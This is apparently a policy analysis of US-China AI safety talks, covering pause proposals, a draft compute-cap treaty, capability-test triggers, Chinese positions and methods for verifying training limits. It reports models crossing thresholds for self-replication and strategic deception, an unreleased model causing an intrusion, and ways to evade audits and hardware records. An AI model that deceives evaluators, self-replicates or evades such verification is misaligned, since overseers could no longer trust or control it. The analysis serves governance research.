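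The pressure to race is also used as an argument against pausing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The center replies that Chinese cooperation could change this calculation. Rendall and his coauthors question Bessent's premise because they see little public sign that China is racing toward superintelligence. If they are right, Washington has more room to slow down alone than Bessent assumes. But they also fear that American talk of a race could start one.

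### Proposals from mild to strict

The US government has already limited some releases. Besides the order against Fable 5, officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). But an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, so people who worry about loss of control also want limits on development.

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to begin that discussion. It proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" from AI, a phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, and agree that such a threat would require them to slow development. A working group would decide how. The center also wanted both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, arguing that keeping such methods secret would only make others more likely to lose control of their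 models. The September agreement included a warning channel and a further exchange, both of which the center had asked for, but it did not define a threat or mention the pace of development.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, set out a more ambitious plan in July. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that, in the scenario, several shocks like the arrival of Mythos persuade American officials that they can't control events while the race continues. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically "an arms control deal", in which each country can take its time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners.

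The strictest proposal is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could carry out a ban on superintelligence. Over 50,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a moratorium, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

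The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers could use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the training in advance, and below 10²² it would be unrestricted. Models that already exist could receive no more than 10²³ operations of further training. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would reach the legal limit in under three hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take two years to reach it.

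Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign this soon, so they sketch a hypothetical path in stages. The two presidents would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The governments would then open secure channels and give notice of large training runs. Later they would test ways of checking compliance and negotiate the limits. The channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the presidents have not made the promise about cyberattacks.

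Rendall and his coauthors want the United States and China to act together but don't propose limits. They doubt that a moratorium could last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They prefer joint safety research and want each country to share its solutions even if the other doesn't. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

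| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | Duration | Parties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow automated AI research | None | None | US government, with international partners | None |
| Rendall and colleagues | Nothing; they favor joint safety research | None | Open-ended | US and China | None |
| Center for American Progress | Pace of frontier development, by means still to be decided | A "genuine security threat", not yet defined | Not set | US and China | None |
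| *AI 2040* | Frontier development, through joint regulation | A political decision after several alarming models | Until about 2040 | US and China, then other countries with major AI programs or chip industries | Destruction of computing capacity built since the deal |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, and research on better algorithms | 10²⁴ operations | Unlimited | US and China, then as many countries as possible | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |

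### A pause triggered by hacking ability

The Center for American Progress does not define its trigger, and a hypothetical example shows why a definition would be hard to agree on. Suppose the two governments decide that a developer must stop training new models once one of its models completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least half of ten attempts. In the UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview, the April version succeeded three times and the May version six times, so Anthropic could have continued after the April version but would have had to stop after the May one.

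Ten attempts are too few for such an important decision. A model whose true success rate is 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, which would cause an unnecessary pause. A model with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, in which case its developer would wrongly continue. With 100 attempts, the chance of either mistake falls below 3%.

But more attempts don't correct for weak elicitation. Suppose an American developer gives its model a modest computing budget and measures a success rate of 40%. Chinese testers try the same model with ten times the budget and measure 60%. Both sides report their results honestly, but Washington thinks the developer is within the rules and Beijing thinks it has broken them. An even bigger budget might not settle the disagreement, since some models were still improving on such a simulation when McFadyen and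 colleagues stopped testing. The developer also has a reason to test badly, because a low score allows it to continue.

A pause would also come late, because the developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and stopping further training doesn't remove the abilities the model already has. The governments could allow for this by pausing at a success rate of 10%. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the governments might halt development over a model that couldn't get past a real security team.

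Companies' if-then commitments also use capability triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that some of them require a halt to development if safeguards prove insufficient. A company can apply such a rule using its own judgment, but two rival governments would need a test whose result both accept, and they don't have one for hacking.

### Limiting compute instead

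Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They chose to limit the computing power used in training instead, because a government can calculate it beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training. Inspectors can also agree on how many operations went into a model even if they disagree about whether it is dangerous.

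But computing power is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer using 10²⁴ operations two years after the treaty took effect could build a model that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, or 27 × 10²⁴ after three years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself.

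This is why the draft treaty also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is its most intrusive provision. Existing models could still become more dangerous without anyone breaking the rules, because people could get more out of them by letting them use more computing power on each task.

A compute limit also needs capability tests. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set the limit low to leave a margin and would have the treaty's technical body test the permitted models and adjust the limit. A poor test would do less harm here than under a capability trigger, because it might leave the limit too high for a while rather than prevent a necessary pause altogether.

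### What limits would cost

Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled experts on the talks, argues in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing may see such deals as a covert way to contain China. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, where China seems to be building toward parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. Some Americans, by contrast, worry that limits would give up their country's lead.

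Both the United States and China could object to the draft treaty. It would put the same cap on new models in both countries, so the American advantage in chips would count for much less. But existing models would stay in use, and Americans own the best of them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead, but they think a lead is worth little if it ends in a system nobody controls. They also offer China an equal veto over the treaty's decisions. These answers will persuade only people who already think loss of control is likely.

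Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but can't give a country a reason to keep its promises as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Scher and colleagues reply that a country which cheated successfully would endanger itself along with everyone else. Their draft treaty also relies on penalties, but these would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the treaty's council needs consensus to act and either country could block a finding against itself. The other could still act alone, since the draft allows military strikes as a last resort, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

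Limits would also delay useful technology. Scher and colleagues would keep current models running and allow exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars, but they concede that the world would lose some benefits. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Kapoor and Narayanan think such estimates have no sound basis. Even if the 10% figure is right, the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A decade's delay that cut the risk to 2% would be much easier to defend than one that cut it to 9%.

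Many supporters of pacing would therefore prepare now and decide later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories of "softpedaling" the danger, while thezvi defended their caution as necessary to get so many people to sign. The two sides disagree about whether people will recognize the moment to stop. Events in 2026 support both, since Anthropic recognized Mythos Preview's hacking ability before release but OpenAI missed two months of warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. Preparation makes sense either way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years, so governments that waited for a clear warning would not have them in time.

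### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some members of Congress want limits without waiting for China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could veto either measure.

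The listed precursor traits would trigger the ban, so enforcing it would require reliable tests for those traits. A broad reading of the list could cover models already in use, as Reason's headline suggests. The ban would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An international agreement would still need domestic law to put it into effect. Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and a treaty on AI would require a similar law.

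## What Chinese officials and researchers want, and the place of wider bodies

Any joint limit on frontier models would need China's consent, and people in China differ about what they want from Washington. Officials talk mainly about having equal access to AI and keeping it under human control. Researchers at universities and think tanks have made more specific proposals, and some of them criticize Beijing as well as Washington. China has also set up an international AI organization without the United States.

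### Official aims

Xi gave his fullest public account of China's aims on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for open innovation, secure and controllable AI, respect for different cultures, and global governance with an important role for the United Nations (UN). On security, he asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage, he urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials often use this language to criticize American technology restrictions.

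Xi also called for measures to prevent "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but doubted that it meant Chinese leaders share Western researchers' worries about alignment. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" broadly, to include preserving people's own judgment. The two presidents could therefore both endorse "human control" and mean different things by it.

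Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the speech did mark a change, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI. Lu thinks officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are nearing the frontier. If Lu is right, McGuire's plan to put China 18 to 24 months behind might make its officials worry less about dangerous capabilities. But Lu also acknowledged that the change might be opportunistic, and one speech is weak evidence of what a government will do.

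Officials are much more specific about access. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs over five years and regional centers for applying the technology. In October, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that every country should have the basic capability to develop AI independently, according to the Chinese news agency report *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Li and Xie, 2026). This aim conflicts with Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, because the cheapest way to give poorer countries that capability is through open-weight models, which are available to everyone else as well.

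In Shanghai, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, but Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models, though it is unclear whether officials are worried about safety or about losing Chinese know-how.

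The Chinese objection to export controls is partly practical. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that the controls have not stopped AI from spreading, may hurt the countries that impose them, and make others less willing to cooperate on safety. They propose a global framework centered on the UN. Both their report and the one Qiao and colleagues wrote a year later came from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, and a Cambridge researcher co-led both.

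### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

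Most of the first signatories were in Asia (12) or Africa (10), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at the end of July, the ministry reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Xi announced in July that the organization had "come into being", but in November Guo was still describing work to get it running.

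WAICO's priorities have little to do with dangerous capabilities. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), another Xinhua report, lists them as training and technology for developing countries, practical projects that match countries' needs with what others can supply, and support for the UN. According to the report, membership will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development. That assurance probably helped attract members, but it makes WAICO unlikely to adopt the kind of limits Scher and colleagues want.

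Western specialists were skeptical of WAICO. In a July discussion summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They pointed out that it had no Western members and few African ones, and suggested that Chinese companies had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than the government had through diplomacy. Some worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, would split the world into two camps. But Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

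### Xiao's proposals and other Chinese views

The most useful Chinese agenda for the talks came from a scholar, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published on September 3, sets out what the two governments could discuss. She groups the risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, as the international report by Bengio and colleagues does.

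Xiao would start with misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, where she sees the clearest chance of early cooperation. Bessent also made this a priority in May. The two countries could work together against fraud and deepfakes, for example by making their systems for labeling AI-generated content compatible. They could also identify types of critical infrastructure that need protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities. But a negative list would also cover what governments do, and neither side would find it easy to discuss its own cyber operations.

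Xiao puts malfunctions of frontier models next. She wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly and compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways of classifying and reporting incidents. Singer and Sheehan make a similar proposal from the American side. Xiao puts effects on society last, though she thinks they may be the easiest place to show goodwill, because both governments worry about children's use of AI and about jobs.

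She is especially concerned that one government could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. She would start by designating emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and let them develop into a fuller crisis system. Three weeks later, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Xiao criticizes both governments. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for serious technical talks but, when she wrote, had not published a clear agenda or specific objectives, which left the Americans to shape many of the proposed topics. Her criticism of Beijing still largely applies, because the September agreement committed China to a dialogue and a channel but not to publishing a list of what it wants to discuss.

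She also asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new American chip limits, so avoiding such restrictions was not a strict precondition. But a meeting between presidents is weak evidence of whether Chinese scientists would have felt free to share their methods.

Xiao cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to cooperate, because an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) helped the company respond. The incident shows that open models are useful to defenders, but Hugging Face could download the model without anyone in China cooperating.

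Other Chinese experts want different things. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey from May 2026, summarizes several of them:

- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers would join it, and the United States and China would work out detailed rules for assessing risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would need to agree on red lines within them.
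- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges on incidents, evaluation methods and red teams. Cai says that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and that safety must not become an excuse for treating civilian AI and open-source models as security threats.
- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead other countries toward effective governance.

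These experts and some of their colleagues disagree about chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. The paper argues that China is willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept American licenses as a substitute for fair access to the market. It also raises concerns about Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and spread them worldwide. A Chinese delegation that held this view could take part in Xiao's working group but still judge the talks by what Washington did about chips.

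Qiao and colleagues put less weight on catastrophe than many American researchers do. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing problems, and say that too little is known about what would trigger a catastrophic loss of control. They still recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. They also want ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. Their report does not represent the Chinese government or the contributors' employers.

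### What Chinese developers do about dangerous capabilities

Shanghai AI Laboratory runs the best-known Chinese tests, and its July 2025 evaluation covered 18 models. For each risk, the researchers considered where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it, and which abilities that would require. They then tested each model and compared its results with the yellow and red lines in the laboratory's framework.

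No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a model improves AI systems without effective human oversight. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, but most models stayed below it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were good at changing people's opinions. On biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said that firmer conclusions would need a more detailed study of the threats. Anthropic reached a similarly uncertain result with Mythos Preview after trials with human participants.

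These results are also out of date. The reassuring finding on cyberattacks came nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Chinese models have improved greatly since.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. Their commitments included maintaining safety teams and testing their models with red teams. Zhipu had already signed the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit that May, which include publishing the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. But METR's *Common Elements* study compared the safety policies of 12 companies, none of them Chinese. Chinese companies may do more testing than they publish, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

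Chinese law requires security assessments for public AI services, which American federal law does not, but these assessments mostly concern the content of a model's answers. The technical standard behind them lists 31 risks, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. A model could pass and still be able to write a dangerous exploit. The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered an accident like the one at OpenAI, which involved a model that was still internal. Lu describes China's requirements for the underlying models as "modest".

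China's national emergency response plan has listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks since 2025. That gives officials a reason to prepare, but developers also need to know which test results or accidents should activate the plan. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recommend compulsory safety policies, which would specify these triggers.

China differs most from Britain in public testing by government experts. No Chinese government body has published results comparable to the UK AI Security Institute's for Mythos Preview before a leading Chinese company released a model. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclose more about their own tests and accidents than Chinese developers do.

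American practice has serious gaps as well. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June executive order does not directly mention testing, and gives no reason for the government's early access to a model except to decide whether it is "covered". The institute that houses the Commerce Department's testing center has only a consultative role. The American tests are better than China's compulsory assessments, which largely overlook dangerous capabilities, but they are voluntary. Britain's institute also depends on companies' cooperation.

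### The wider routes

Several international bodies could discuss the same risks as the US-China talks. They differ in who belongs to them and what they can do.

| Forum | Membership | Technical competence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | Two governments | Potentially high, but neither has named a technical team | Fast when both leaders want it; either can suspend it | Weak among countries left out |
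| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | High | Fairly fast | Limited by its small membership |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members; 40 experts on the panel | High on the panel, uneven in the dialogue | Slow; the next session is in May 2027 | Broadest |
| AI summits | Varies; has included both powers | Low at the meetings, high in the scientific report they set up | A meeting every year or so | Moderate |
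| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Supply chains more than safety | Fast for projects among members | Members only |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, without the United States | Not yet shown | Still being set up | Some in developing countries |
| Track II dialogues | Invited experts | High | Fast to reach conclusions, with no power to carry them out | Rests on the participants' reputations |

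The network of AI safety institutes is the best equipped for work on the evaluation gap. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with Britain, the European Union, Japan and six other members. Members have tested the same models together to find out why laboratories get different results, the sort of comparison Knight and Singer want between American and Chinese laboratories. China was not invited as a founder, and in February 2025 it set up its own network of institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Admitting a Chinese institute to tests of open-weight models would be an easy way to start, since the weights are already public, but American officials would still have to accept a Chinese partner.

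All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but the United States sent only a working-level delegation, and the General Assembly has so far provided for just one more session. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Delegates therefore have to divide their attention between dangerous capabilities and the more immediate needs of countries that have little AI of their own.

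The UN's scientific panel has more expertise. Its 40 members, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, presented their first report in Geneva and warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. They made no policy recommendations because they wanted governments of all kinds to trust their findings. Washington and Beijing could use such findings as common ground, but others have to turn them into decisions.

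China has regularly attended the AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England in 2023, it joined the United States and other countries in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The summits have produced few obligations, but the first led to the international safety report that Xiao now uses to organize her agenda.

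Pax Silica would be the natural place for Washington to coordinate with its friends on chips and model access, but it has done little on dangerous capabilities. Tanner and colleagues summarize participants as saying that, after the government's order against Fable 5, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

Scientists have made the most progress in agreeing on substance. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western researchers endorsed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xiao thinks that such expert groups have already done much of the technical work and that the remaining obstacles are mainly political. But Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and some fear that taking part could make future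 travel harder. Xiao suggests meeting virtually or in neutral countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), argued that even a limited official dialogue gives people on the Chinese side a "green light from the top" to engage.

### Whether the two powers should agree first

The argument for starting with the United States and China rests largely on where frontier models are developed. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between the two on how to test models would affect most frontier developers, while an agreement among the other 191 UN members would exclude nearly all of them. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize doubted that the General Assembly would achieve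 much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on particular issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

People in other countries have reason to fear a private bargain between the US and China. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Cai likewise warns against a closed club of technological powers. Suppose the two governments agreed to stop their developers from publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. Criminals would find such models harder to get, but so would a bank in Kenya or a software company in Brazil that needed one for defense. Both governments would keep the models for themselves, and they could do so without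 consulting the countries that bore much of the harm.

Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for two powers drafting an agreement that other countries then help shape. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and most of them eventually joined. India stayed out because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Sun's proposal would similarly start with a statement by two presidents, followed by one that includes other nuclear powers and the UN.

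How early other countries need to be involved depends on what the United States and China are agreeing to. An incident channel or a comparison of testing methods places no restrictions on anyone else, so the two governments have little reason to wait for a wider body. They could publish the general lessons afterward for countries that have no testing institute. A rule on who may have powerful models, however, would apply to other countries, which would also be asked to help enforce it. The two governments could draft such a rule, but they would need to let other countries change it before it took effect.

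## What talks would give away and whether promises could be checked

Some critics fear that an exchange on testing methods would teach a rival or a criminal how to get more out of a dangerous model. Critics of binding rules doubt that either country could tell whether the other was obeying them. Both objections are strong against some proposals and weak against others.

### Safety knowledge that helps a rival or an attacker

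Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways joint safety work could backfire. It could make the best models more capable everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

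They judged that written safety protocols and research on verification carry the least risk, and that evaluations and shared infrastructure carry more. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, while evaluations are riskier because testers often find ways to improve a model's performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" turned out to make it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. The ranking is based on judgment rather than measurements, and it predates the models of 2026.

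"Evaluations" is also a broad category. The table divides safety knowledge more finely.

| What the two sides share | Benefit | What could leak | A way to share less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Both look for the same dangers | Very little, unless a category reveals an unfamiliar route to harm | Use published lists and leave out detailed scenarios |
| Test methods | Fewer falsely reassuring results | Elicitation techniques that improve any model | Describe sample sizes, effort and decision rules, but not prompts or tools |
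| Test questions | Comparable scores | Hazardous facts, and a target to train toward | Use harmless substitutes and keep some questions secret |
| Results | Warning that an ability has arrived | The strength of unreleased models, and which attacks work | Report broad bands, for released models only |
| Safeguards | Fewer models that criminals can misuse | Gaps in the filters | Share designs but not detection rules or known bypasses |
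| Access to models | Each side can check the other's claims | Outputs for distillation, and clues to how the model works | Supervise sessions and cap the number of queries, or use open-weight models |

A rival state and a criminal would want different rows of this table. A Chinese laboratory has its own biologists and hackers, so it would gain most from elicitation techniques and information about unreleased models, while a criminal would gain most from hazardous facts and known ways to bypass safeguards. An exchange that left out all four would still cover risk categories, trial design and the rules for clearing a model.

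Test questions need particular care. Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone trying to build a dangerous ability could use a precise measure of it to track their progress. A developer could also train a model on the questions and raise its score without making it any safer. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep at least part of their test suites secret.

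Sharing a result can give away information even without technical detail. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found, but other developers still learned that looking for such weaknesses was worthwhile. An American official who told a Chinese counterpart that an unreleased model had passed some test would give away the same kind of information.

The two laboratories could also use cryptography to check that neither changes its results after seeing the other's. Suppose both test the same open-weight model. Each runs its results through a formula that produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and they swap codes before they swap results. The code doesn't reveal the results, but it would no longer match them if a laboratory changed them. Each laboratory has to combine its results with a long random number before computing the code, because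 otherwise the other could try every possible score until one produced the same code.

Research on verification also gives away some information, although Bucknall and colleagues rank it among the safest subjects. Inspectors in a data center may learn how its owners protect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could guide people trying to evade the restrictions. A partner might also build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying people to find flaws. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

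How much talks would give away depends on what the other side already knows. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in 2017, and scientists from the two countries also work together on AI safety. Much of what they would say in an official exchange has probably already been published. The objection is therefore weak against talks about published methods and decision rules, but strong against sharing elicitation techniques or giving a rival's experts free use of an unreleased model.

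### Which promises can be checked

A promise is easier to check when it concerns something visible. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies. Kimmel calls the pledge unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. By contrast, anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, and a government knows whether it has received a promised notification.

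Limits on training are harder to check because the work happens inside buildings, on chips that do many other jobs. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about weapons that use AI, because checking them would require armed forces to reveal how their systems work. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 is among these hardest cases to verify.

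According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that developers had described their declared work accurately, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no large data centers were hidden. No single method covers all of this. The ratings in the table's last column draw on that paper and on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms.

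| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by developers | Contradictions in what a company reports | Whatever the company leaves out | Usable now, but weak without audits |
| Inspection of data centers | Undeclared chips and tampering at a known site | Work done between visits, and unknown sites | Technically ready, but needs the host's consent |
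| Chip counting | Large numbers of missing chips | Small diversions, and what the chips are doing | Partly in place; a full registry needs more engineering |
| Hardware records of training | Training that differs from the declaration | Chips outside the system, and skillful forgeries | Still in research |
| Outside evaluators | False claims about a model they can test | Models they never see, and abilities they fail to elicit | In use, mostly by voluntary agreement |
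| Intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Small or well-guarded projects | Long established, but with an unknown record on AI |

### Audits and records of training

Declarations are the easiest place to start. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that a basic version of this scheme would not hold up against companies with a strong reason to cheat, but estimates that tougher audits could keep the error to about 6%.

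An audit with a 6% error could support a slowdown but not the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that slows down cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20%, and a 6% error would barely obscure such a large change. But a company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the treaty's limit in about two days by running 6% of them at full speed.

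Hardware records would be more precise. While a model trains, the system saves copies of its weights at intervals, with commitments that prevent the developer from altering them later. Inspectors rerun the training for a random sample of these intervals on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same weights. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, inspectors who reran 60 random intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one that was falsified.

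This method can't find a training run that left no records. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the time on every chip, and engineers are working on several ways to do that:

- Software can already recognize AI training from a data center's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. But Ansari notes that this figure comes from cooperative settings, and that nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work.
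- Sensors can measure the current that a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200 with episodes of training hidden inside declared "serving", or answering users' requests. A test on one type of chip is a long way from a working system in a data center.
- Devices on the network can record everything that enters or leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would place them where a data center connects to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

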